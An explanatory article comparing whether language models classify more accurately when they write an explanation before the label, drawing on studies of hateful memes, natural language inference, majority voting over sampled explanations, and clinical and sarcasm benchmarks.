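# Explaining before labelling: effects on classification accuracy and when it pays off

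## Two ways to get a label from a language model

Classification is the task of assigning an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as marking a review as positive or negative, or a post as breaking a platform's rules or not. A language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can output the label at once or write an explanation first and then the label. Researchers in content moderation call the second method "explain-then-detect". The two methods can produce different labels from the same model and input, and researchers have compared their accuracy since 2018.

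Hateful memes make a good test case, because the evidence for the label often lies in the combination of image and caption. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a meme that shows dogs under the caption "a group of men". The picture and the caption are each harmless, but together they liken men to animals. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020), which presents Facebook's dataset of 10,000 memes, defines hate speech as attacks on people for characteristics such as sex, religion or disability, and it counts comparisons with animals as attacks. The correct label for the dog meme is therefore "hateful".

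Kiela and colleagues built their dataset so that a classifier could not succeed by looking at only the image or only the caption of a meme. Their example, which is milder than the real data, is the caption "love the way you smell today", which is mean over a picture of a skunk and friendly over one of roses. For each hateful meme, they looked for a replacement image or caption that would make it harmless, and added the harmless versions to the data. Trained annotators who relabelled the test memes got 84.7% of them right.

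A model can answer for the dog meme in three orders. The wording in this table is invented.

| Order | What the model writes | What the label can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | Hateful. | The meme and the instructions |
| Explanation-first | The picture shows dogs and the caption calls them men. Likening men to animals is dehumanising. Hateful. | The meme, the instructions and the explanation |
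| Label-first | Hateful. The picture shows dogs and the caption calls them men. Likening men to animals is dehumanising. | The meme and the instructions |

Mei and colleagues print two real, less tidy explanations of this meme, from differently trained versions of one vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). One version described a visual pun in a common internet format and answered "benign". The other described the caption as degrading to men, added that using a dog was an example of speciesism, and answered "hateful".

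### Why the order matters

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and everything it has written so far. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. For an input *x* and an output of *n* tokens, the probability of the whole output is therefore a product:

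p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each factor is conditioned only on earlier tokens, so nothing the model writes later can change a token it has already written. With *d* for the label and *e* for the explanation, the three orders are as follows. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the two orders that include an explanation in much the same form.

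- Direct labelling: the model draws *d* from p(d | x).
- Explanation-first: it draws *e* from p(e | x), then *d* from p(d | x, e).
- Label-first: it draws *d* from p(d | x), then *e* from p(e | x, d).

When a model gives its label before its explanation, the explanation cannot have influenced the label, however convincing it sounds. This makes label-first output a useful control in experiments, because it contains the same kind of text as explanation-first output without that influence. Label-first and direct labelling can still produce different labels, because asking for an explanation changes the prompt, and so changes *x*, and because training a model on label-first examples changes the model, and so changes p(d | x).

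When the model explains first, its label also depends on which explanation it happens to sample. The same model may explain the dog meme as a pun on one run and as an insult on the next. Its overall chance of answering "hateful" is the average of p(d | x, e) over all the explanations it might write, weighted by their probabilities. A single run samples only one of those explanations.

Many recent models write out their reasoning by default, so an experimenter who wants a direct label has to suppress it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this by starting the model's output with an empty reasoning section, and the model then gave its classification directly.

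### Prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user describes the task in words, with no examples ("zero-shot") or with a few worked ones ("few-shot"), and the description determines the order of the output. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compares prompting methods on text classification with the parameters frozen, so the methods differ only in what the model writes before its label.

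Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model on pairs of inputs and target outputs. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each target token more probable, given the input and the target tokens before it. The target may be a label alone, an explanation followed by a label, or a label followed by an explanation.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own outputs instead of learning from a target text. A scoring rule gives each output a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several outputs for the same input, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model labels one meme four times and is right once, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so training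 makes the correct output more likely, including any explanation that preceded the label, and makes the three wrong outputs less likely.

### Measuring a classifier

Suppose that a classifier sees 1,000 memes, of which 200 are hateful.

| | Classifier outputs "hateful" | Classifier outputs "benign" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 hateful memes | 150 | 50 |
| 800 benign memes | 40 | 760 |

The classifier is right on 910 memes, an accuracy of 91%, but a program that always answered "benign" would reach 80%. Precision is the share of flagged memes that are hateful, here 150 of 190, or 79%. Recall is the share of hateful memes that the classifier flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 77%, and it falls sharply if either of them is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The benign class has an F1 of 94%, so macro F1 is about 86%.

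These figures all depend on the threshold at which the classifier flags an input. A language model can provide a score instead of just a label. Chegini and colleagues let the model finish its explanation, if it writes one, then append the opening of the answer field and read the probabilities of the two possible label words. Users can then flag only inputs whose score exceeds a threshold they choose.

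ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Kiela and colleagues recommended it as the main measure for their dataset. They also recommended reporting accuracy, because it is easier to interpret and half of their test memes are hateful.

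A moderation service, however, has to use one threshold, usually a strict one, because a false alarm blocks a legitimate user. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the classifier flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Recall at 1% false positives is the recall when the threshold is raised until the classifier flags at most 1% of benign inputs, here eight memes. If 90 of the 200 hateful memes still score above that threshold, recall is 45%. Two classifiers with the same accuracy can differ widely on this measure.

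### The origin of the comparison in e-SNLI

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) built some models that explain before labelling and others that label before explaining, and Sun traces both orders back to that work. The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Camburu and colleagues paid crowd workers to add explanations to SNLI, an existing collection of 570,000 labelled pairs. Each worker saw a pair and its correct label, highlighted the important words and then wrote a reason for the label. For the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction, and the worker's reason was that holding a stick means using one's hands.

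The models were small recurrent networks, much weaker than today's language models. In PredictAndExplain, which is label-first, a classifier chose the label, then a second component generated an explanation that began with the label word. ExplainThenPredict used two separately trained networks. The first read the sentence pair and wrote an explanation, and the second chose the label from that explanation alone.

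Camburu and colleagues thought explaining first was "a more natural approach for solving inference", because one thinks of the reason and then decides based on it. They also argued that it was practical, because in their data a reader can usually tell from an explanation alone which label it supports. A network given only the human-written explanations predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. They conceded that this does not hold in general. For example, the explanation "A woman is a person" helps to show both that a woman being in the park entails a person being in the park and that it contradicts the park being empty.

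| Model | Order | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent, trained on labels only | Direct labelling | 84.01% |
| PredictAndExplain | Label-first | 83.96% |
| ExplainThenPredict, basic version | Explanation-first | 81.59% |
| ExplainThenPredict, with attention | Explanation-first | 81.71% |

The figures are averages over repeated training runs, with standard deviations of less than half a point, so the loss of more than two points under ExplainThenPredict is not noise. Most of it probably came from the generated explanations, since the label network did well with human ones. When the researchers graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand, they found 49.8% correct for the basic explanation-first model and 64.27% for the version with attention, which lets the network focus on particular words of the input. The figure for PredictAndExplain was 34.68%, counted only over the pairs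 it had labelled correctly. Camburu and colleagues thought it was worth losing a little accuracy to have more trust that a correct label had the right reasons behind it.

It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to order. The label network in ExplainThenPredict did not receive the two sentences as input, so it lost any detail that the explanation left out. A present-day model that explains first can still use the whole input when it produces the label. The researchers also chose the settings for PredictAndExplain by label accuracy on validation data, but chose those for ExplainThenPredict by how well they predicted the human explanations. A model selected for its explanations may well be less accurate on labels, whichever it writes first.

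The explanation-first order returned in 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The method was meant mainly to raise accuracy on arithmetic and other multi-step problems, as Sun notes, and only secondarily to give the user a reason.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Both models should train on the same examples, with the same information about each. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) did this when they fine-tuned models to predict dementia from medical histories. They changed only the format of the target and kept the patient records and labels the same. In another test, they moved the label in front of the explanation without changing the explanation's text.

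Explanations can also carry extra information about the correct answer. Hee, Chong and Lee (2023), in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, collected human-written reasons for 3,228 hateful memes. Their annotators could see which characteristic each meme attacked and the type of attack, and the reasons they wrote name the group under attack. A model trained on such text learns more about each meme than one trained on "hateful" or "benign", and if it does better, the extra detail may be the reason. The remedy is to give the direct labeller the detailed categories too.

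Results depend on the learning rate, the wording of the prompt and how the software picks tokens, and researchers have an incentive to tune a new method more than the methods they compare it with. Su and colleagues tested each of their three main target formats with the same 168 combinations of settings, for 504 configurations in total. Using the same settings can still favour one format if another works best with settings that weren't tested, so it is worth comparing each format's best result as well as its average. For prompted models, Guo and colleagues used the same prompt template throughout and repeated every configuration five times.

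A direct label takes a token or two, while an explanation may take hundreds. Guo and colleagues found that many reasoning methods multiplied the number of tokens by 10 to 100. The same money might have bought a direct label from a larger model. A comparison should therefore match or report the computation each method uses, including in training. Mei and colleagues gave their method and their GRPO baseline about four hours each on eight GPUs, but ran their supervised fine-tuning baselines on one.

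**Unreadable outputs.** A program has to extract the label from the model's output, which sometimes contains none. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of answer and explanation, not the prompt or output format. Without fine-tuning, explanation-first outputs were harder to parse. One model often wrapped its answer in code formatting, replied that none of the options applied, or wrote a new caption instead of choosing between the two given.

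How researchers treat such cases can decide the result. If 60 of 1,000 outputs are unreadable and the model is right on 85% of the others, its accuracy is 85% if the researcher drops the failures and 79.9% if the researcher counts them as errors. Reading the probabilities of the label words, as Chegini and colleagues did, avoids the problem, but commercial services do not always provide those probabilities. With hateful material, the model may not answer at all. Mei and colleagues left OpenAI's reasoning models out of their comparison because the service blocked more than 30% of the requests.

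## How a written explanation changes the label that follows

When a model explains first, its overall chance of giving a label is an average over the explanations it might write. Let *x* be the input, *z* the explanation and *y* the label. (*z* and *y* replace the earlier *e* and *d*, because a theory described below uses those letters for other quantities.) The average is then

p(y | x, explaining first) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

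The sum has a term for every possible explanation, so nobody can compute it exactly. Explaining first raises accuracy if the explanations a model tends to write lead it to the correct label more often than labelling directly does.

### What an explanation can add

The model writes its explanation from the input, its own parameters and the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. The random numbers have nothing to do with the correct label. Anyone who had the input and could make full use of everything in the parameters would therefore learn nothing more about the label by reading the explanation. (A model that can search the web while it reasons is different, because the search results are new input.)

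Information theory has a general version of this point, the data processing inequality. It states that no function *t* of the input *X* can carry more information about the label *Y* than *X* itself does, or I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality ignores limits on computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with an encrypted text, which holds as much information about its topic as the original because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, whereas a reader with limited power can name the topic only after someone has decrypted the text. A language model also has limited computing power, so writing an explanation can help it by giving it more computation or by retrieving knowledge that its parameters hold but that a direct answer would not use.

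The extra computation comes from running the model again for every token, with each run passing through a fixed number of layers. An explanation of 200 tokens adds 200 runs before the label, and each can build on the results of the earlier ones. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps even when the text is meaningless. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash factual questions and replaced its reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. On the first set, results got worse when the filler ran beyond about 2,000 tokens.

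Real explanations still did better than filler, and Gekhman and colleagues traced much of the difference to recalling facts. They listed the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than meaningless text of similar length. For example, the model misidentified the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but named him correctly when it had a list of the earlier kings. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–15% of facts they had not stored.

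These experiments used factual questions rather than classification. To classify a hateful meme, a model might need to retrieve the meaning of a coded phrase in the caption. If it never learned the phrase, a longer explanation is unlikely to help it work out the meaning.

### Why the average can differ from the direct prediction

If one coherent probability distribution covered explanations and labels together, the label predictions averaged over explanations would equal the direct prediction. This need not hold for a language model, because it computes the direct label from the input followed by a request for the label, and each explained label from a context that also includes an explanation. Ordinary training fits the prediction in each context to the text that followed similar contexts, without requiring the predictions to agree with one another.

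Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give a reason why writing an explanation first may improve a model's prediction. Suppose the question is about the climate of France's capital. The training text may rarely mention "France's capital" alongside a climate, but it often mentions France with Paris, and Paris with its weather. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use these two well-learned links instead of the poorly learned direct one.

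Explanations can also shift a prediction without good reason. A coherent reasoner's expected later belief must equal its present one. If it expected to become more confident of rain by thinking about it, it would have reason to be more confident already. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested six models against this rule on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about academic papers. A separate language model rated how strongly the reasoning favoured a proposition at different points. In 51 of 54 chain-of-thought set-ups, a higher initial belief predicted a more upward revision, so the models tended to drift towards their first view. The effect at each step was small. In forecasting, an initial belief 0.5 higher went with a revision about 0.02 higher. The researchers took the initial belief from the opening of a written answer, so they did not compare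 direct labels with explained ones.

Labelling directly and explaining first can differ in accuracy even when both give the correct label the same probability. Suppose a meme is hateful, and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.6 both directly and on average over its explanations. A direct labeller usually outputs the more probable label, in which case it is right every time. A model that samples one explanation is right on 60% of runs. If both probabilities were 0.4, the direct labeller would always be wrong and the explaining model would be right 40% of the time.

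### A worked example

Suppose a model explains each meme by naming the cue that decides its label, such as the comparison of men with dogs. It names the right cue with probability 0.70, and its label is then correct with probability 0.95. After a wrong cue, such as a harmless pun or the wrong target group, its label is correct with probability 0.30. Its accuracy is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.665 + 0.090 = 0.755

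If the same model reaches 0.80 with direct labelling, explaining first costs it 4.5 percentage points, even though a correct explanation makes the label almost certain. To find the cue rate *q* at which the two methods tie, set the accuracies equal:

0.95q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.80, so q = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77

The model would have to name the right cue on more than about 77% of memes for explaining first to improve accuracy. The required rate rises with the accuracy of direct labelling. If direct accuracy were 90%, the cue rate would have to exceed about 92%, and if direct accuracy were above 95%, even perfect cues would not be enough. The result also depends on how often the model chooses the correct label after a wrong cue. If it did so half the time, its accuracy would be 81.5%, and explaining first would be more accurate than direct labelling at the original cue rate of 70%.

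Gekhman and colleagues measured a similar gap on their factual questions. They checked the facts in each explanation by web search, then compared explanations with no factual errors to those with at least one. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right after 41.4% of the error-free explanations and 26.4% of those with errors. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. The gap shrank but remained when the researchers compared explanations for the same question.

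In the worked example, the memes on which a model names the wrong cue are probably harder than the rest, so supplying the right cue might not raise its accuracy on them to 0.95. If it doesn't, the true break-even rate is higher than 0.77.

### Sampling several explanations and voting

The label from a single run depends on one explanation, so a natural remedy is to sample several. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency. The model writes several explanations of the same input, each followed by a label, and the most common label becomes the final answer. Guo and colleagues describe it as a Monte Carlo method that estimates the sum over explanations from random samples.

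In the worked example, suppose that each explanation has an independent 0.755 chance of leading to the correct label, whichever meme it concerns. The probability that at least three of five are correct is

0.755⁵ + 5 × 0.755⁴ × 0.245 + 10 × 0.755³ × 0.245² ≈ 0.90

Voting would then turn a 4.5-point loss against direct labelling into a 10-point gain, provided that errors vary from one sample to the next. The table compares three models with the same single-run accuracy.

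| How errors arise | One explanation | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has the same independent chance of error | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| The model always names the same cue for a given meme, and only its last step varies | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| The model mislabels the same memes every time | 75.5% | 75.5% |

In the second case, voting raises accuracy from 95% to 99.9% on memes with the right cue, but lowers it from 30% to 16% on the others. With two labels, voting helps on any input where the model is right more than half the time and hurts where it is right less than half the time.

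Wang and colleagues found that voting across several sampled explanations brought large gains on tasks where a single explanation had lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, labelled 85.8% of sentence pairs correctly when it answered directly, 81.0% when it explained first, and 88.4% with voting. On RTE, a similar task with two labels, the figures were 84.8%, 79.1% and 86.3%. Voting takes more computation, since the main experiments sampled 40 explanations for each input, but Wang and colleagues suggest that five or ten would bring most of the gain.

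Later work has found cases closer to the lower rows of the table. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.38, while a single call scored 78.54. When the model got a question wrong, it tended to make the same mistake in at least two runs, such as counting one person twice across two shots.

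*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models. Voting among the answers lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for the first and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the second, because the gains on other questions were larger than the losses. Voting only when the first eight samples disagreed did not improve on voting every time.

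Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding samples. If *N* is the number of samples and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two, *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the number of effective votes as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.3, eight samples are equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that number above about 3.3.

Reasoning makes a model's errors more alike, according to *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026). Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of mathematics and multiple-choice questions, turning reasoning on and off without changing the models' parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. But reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of questions on which fewer than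 half the sampled answers were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled. On one mathematics benchmark, voting among the sampled answers closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, with reasoning on or off.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win with 40% of the votes if the wrong votes split among the others. A classifier with only two labels, such as "hateful" and "benign", cannot benefit from this because every wrong vote goes to the same label, so the correct label needs more than half the votes.

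### Chain of thought as decomposition

None of this predicts which tasks will gain from an explanation. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer a theory that does. They treat a chain of thought as a series of small classification problems that together replace a large one. The theory starts from how a trained classifier's error grows with the number of classes:

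error ≈ c · m^(2/d) · D^(−1/d)

- *m* is the number of classes.
- *D* is the number of training examples.
- *d* is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which inputs vary inside the model.
- *c* is a constant.

The exponent 2/d combines two effects, each contributing a factor of m^(1/d). With more classes, there are fewer training examples of each, so a new input is further from the nearest example of its own class. The classes are also closer together, so the model's predictions have to change more sharply between them.

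Suppose a chain has *n* steps and the model chooses among m_k options at step *k*. If every chain leads to a different answer, the number of possible answers is the product m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ. A model that answers directly has to choose among all of them at once, so its error is proportional to the product of the terms m_k^(2/d). The stepwise error is at most the sum of the errors at each step, so it grows at most in proportion to the sum of the same terms. Explaining first therefore helps when the product exceeds the sum.

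With d = 4, each term m_k^(2/d) is the square root of the number of options.

| Steps | Product (direct answer) | Sum (step by step) | Method with lower predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps of 2 options | 2 | 2.83 | Direct |
| Two steps of 4 options | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| Two steps of 10 options | 10 | 6.32 | Step by step |

For a fixed number of answers, the theory predicts the lowest error when every step has the same number of options, ideally e^(d/2) (*e* ≈ 2.718). The best number of steps is then (2/d) · ln N for *N* possible answers. At d = 4, this means about 7.4 options per step, with 2.3 steps for 100 answers and 0.35 for two, so a binary label isn't worth splitting into steps. Direct labelling already does better with four possible answers, as the top row of the table shows.

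The theory implies that explaining helps when the product exceeds the sum. The case against explaining when the sum is larger is weaker, because the sum is only an upper limit on the stepwise error, which could still be below the direct error.

The theory also assumes that *d* and *D* are the same at every step. Nadgir and colleagues measured *d* inside a Qwen model as it processed human-written solutions to mathematics problems, and found that *d* changed little as the text grew longer. *D* may well differ between steps in content moderation, where a model might train on many labelled memes but few explained ones. The result is also sensitive to *d*, which is hard to measure for a real task. In an image classification test, the researchers' fit gave a *d* of 6.45, while an earlier estimate was about 15. Two equal steps would help only if each had more than 9 options at the lower value, or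 more than 181 at the higher one.

The theory also assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible and errs only in choosing between them. This assumption fails when a model never considers the right reading of a meme. The theory does not account for every benefit of explaining, either. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, filler text with no intermediate steps raised accuracy, and complex questions did not clearly gain more from reasoning than simple ones.

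For hateful memes, the most doubtful assumption is that each class forms one continuous region, so that similar inputs share a label. Nadgir and colleagues tested this by merging 100 kinds of image into larger classes. Error grew with the number of classes when they merged similar kinds, as the theory predicts, but stayed about the same when they merged kinds at random. "Hateful" may be closer to a random merger, since a slur in a caption and a picture of dogs captioned as men have little in common except the label.

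Choosing between two labels can also require solving a larger problem. In one of the researchers' synthetic tasks, the answer was always true or false, but the model had to find it for one of many variables in a branching tree of logical rules. The relevant quantity in the theory is the number of variables, not the two truth values. Similarly, a moderator may need to work out what kind of attack a meme makes and which group it targets before deciding whether it is hateful. With ten kinds of attack and ten groups, that task would resemble the bottom row of the table more than the top one. If so, explanations should help most when they identify the attack and the target, and they should help more with labels that name those categories than with "hateful" or "benign".

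## Which tasks gain and lose when models are only prompted

Researchers can compare the two methods without training by giving one model two prompts. Such comparisons now cover well over a hundred tasks, and explaining first consistently produces large gains only in mathematics and formal logic.

### Gains in mathematics and logic

For *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On all other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. Sprague and colleagues did not count this 0.7-point gain as a success, because explaining takes more computation. A direct labeller could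 have used the same amount to combine its answers to several prompts.

They then ran their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Thirteen datasets covered knowledge, common sense or informal reasoning, giving 182 model-dataset pairs. Chain of thought produced a statistically significant gain in 59 of these pairs, 26 of which were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, which contain exam questions in many subjects. Up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output.

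To find out why chain of thought helps with calculation, the researchers had models write a plan for each problem, as a short program or a set of logical formulas. Answering directly from the plan produced only a small part of the gain. Most of it came when the model worked through the plan step by step, and running the plan in ordinary software usually did better. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, which many classification tasks don't have. But most of the datasets consisted of exam-style questions, so the finding applies to sentiment or moderation only by analogy.

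### Nine models on five classification tasks

Guo and colleagues tested four small and five large models on classification between December 2025 and February 2026. Two of their five datasets have fairly objective labels. AG News contains news items labelled with one of four topics, and TREC contains questions labelled with one of six types of answer. The other three datasets have two labels each and need more interpretation. SST-2 contains positive and negative sentences from film reviews, SemEval-2018 contains ironic and non-ironic tweets, and iSarcasmEval contains tweets that their writers marked as sarcastic or not.

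The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a model wrote one explanation before its label instead of labelling directly.

| Model | News topic | Question type | Film sentiment | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +3.2 | −2.8 | 0.0 | +14.5 | +21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | +5.7 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +17.4 | +26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.9 | −5.8 | −0.3 | −10.1 | −21.3 |
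| GPT-4o-mini | +3.8 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | +1.9 | +2.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −1.9 | +0.7 |

Guo and colleagues report a typical gain of 1 to 3% on large models, whether from one explanation or from a vote over several. But in their accuracy figures, one explanation helped in only 13 of the 25 comparisons on the five large models, and the average change was 0.4 points. Voting raised the average change to 1.1 points.

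Seven of the nine models got worse at sorting questions by type when they explained before labelling. The errors that Guo and colleagues print suggest why. The dataset labels "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" as "human", and a model that answered directly chose that label. After reasoning, it chose "description", which is sensible but doesn't match the dataset's convention. Adding four labelled examples to the prompt, which show the convention, reversed the result for Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy with explanations rose from 78.9% to 87.0%, while its direct accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%. GPT-5.2, also given four examples, scored 93.6% with or without explanations.

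One of the benchmark's more elaborate methods, "tree of thoughts", branches into several partial explanations and scores them. It cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on news topics from 83% to 49%. Guo and colleagues also let some models reason for up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy with this longer reasoning was higher than with direct labelling by more than 5 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 and by 1.4 for GPT-5.2, but lower by 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 for Qwen3-Max.

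The next table sets the average number of tokens per run, including the prompts, against macro F1 averaged over the five tasks.

| Method | GPT-5.2 tokens | GPT-5.2 macro F1 | Qwen3-8B tokens | Qwen3-8B macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labelling | 82,000 | 87.3% | 72,000 | 65.8% |
| One explanation | 170,000 | 87.1% | 124,000 | 73.9% |
| Vote over several explanations | 1,058,000 | 87.7% | 582,000 | 78.0% |
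| Tree of thoughts | 1,405,000 | 88.0% | 2,192,000 | 69.4% |

For these two models, writing one explanation roughly doubled the total number of tokens, and the increases of ten times or more came from methods that write many explanations. But the ratio varies by model. Kimi-K2 used about 14 times as many tokens on news topics when it wrote a single explanation. Direct labelling gave the most F1 per token in 43 of the 45 model-dataset pairs.

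### Whether subjective tasks gain more

Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps more with subjective language because it can bring out implied meanings. The largest gains in the first table are in irony and sarcasm, but they come from Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, whose direct accuracy on sarcasm was 28.6% and 32.1%. Random guessing between two labels averages 50%, and a model that scores far below that has usually given one answer too often.

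This can be checked from the published scores. Of the 1,400 test tweets in iSarcasmEval, 200 are sarcastic, so a model's accuracy and macro F1 together determine roughly how many sarcastic tweets it missed and how many others it wrongly labelled sarcastic, provided nearly all its outputs were readable.

| Model | False alarms on 1,200 ordinary tweets, direct | False alarms, explanation-first | Missed out of 200 sarcastic tweets, direct | Missed, explanation-first |
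|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,000 | 690 | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 950 | 550 | under 5 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 210 | 610 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 610 | 610 | 10 | 10 |

All four small models labelled between half and two-thirds of the tweets sarcastic when they explained first. Gemma and Qwen gained because they had labelled more than 80% sarcastic without explaining. Llama lost 21 points because it had labelled a smaller share sarcastic to begin with. Always answering "not sarcastic" would be right on 85.7% of the tweets, more than any of the small models achieved with any method, but it would detect no sarcasm.

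Without the three models whose defaults shifted so much, the average gain from explaining is 1.3 points on sarcasm, 1.2 on news topics and −0.5 on irony. These results give little support to the idea that subjective tasks gain more. A stricter threshold might have corrected Gemma's and Qwen's direct labels without any explanation, but the benchmark recorded only labels, not the scores needed to test this.

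The results with four labelled examples are more favourable to the claim. The examples raised Qwen3-8B's direct accuracy on sarcasm from 32.1% to 43.9% and its accuracy with explanations from 58.6% to 72.2%, so the gap did not close. With the examples, GPT-5.2, which had no such skew, scored 2.3 points higher on irony and 2.1 higher on sarcasm when it explained first, and at most 0.2 higher on the other three tasks. Reasoning may therefore help somewhat with irony and sarcasm once the model knows how the dataset labels them, but the evidence comes from one model on two datasets.

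### Losses on clinical text

*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations. One prompt asked for the answer alone and the other for step-by-step reasoning first. Reasoning first lowered the average scores of 82 of the 95 models (86.3%). Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.6 points and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while the largest gain among the other 13 models was 2.2. Wu and colleagues also reworded both prompts in four ways for four of the models, and scores fell with reasoning in every version.

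The average score combines classification accuracy with measures for extracting facts and writing summaries, so it does not isolate the effect on classification accuracy. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason before they answer regardless of the prompt, so for them the study compares some reasoning with more reasoning.

Wu and colleagues found that weaker models lost a larger share of their score. On average, the strongest fifth lost 5.8% of the score they got by answering directly, and the weakest fifth lost 9.9%. The strongest fifth lost more in absolute terms, about 2.4 points compared with about 1.7, because the weakest models had lower scores to begin with. Choosing a more capable model from this group would not have prevented the loss.

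In the first of three further analyses to find the cause, Wu and colleagues sorted each model's outputs into ten groups by explanation length and compared both methods on the same inputs. GPT-4o's loss grew from roughly 5% with the shortest explanations to 15% with the longest. Direct scores fell much less across the same groups, so the difficulty of the inputs does not account for the whole pattern. Some records may still be confusing in a way that produces explanations that are both long and wrong.

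They also used software to extract the medical concepts from each record and each explanation. Reasoning reduced accuracy less when the explanation covered more of the record's concepts and added fewer that were not in the record. Explanations that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count.

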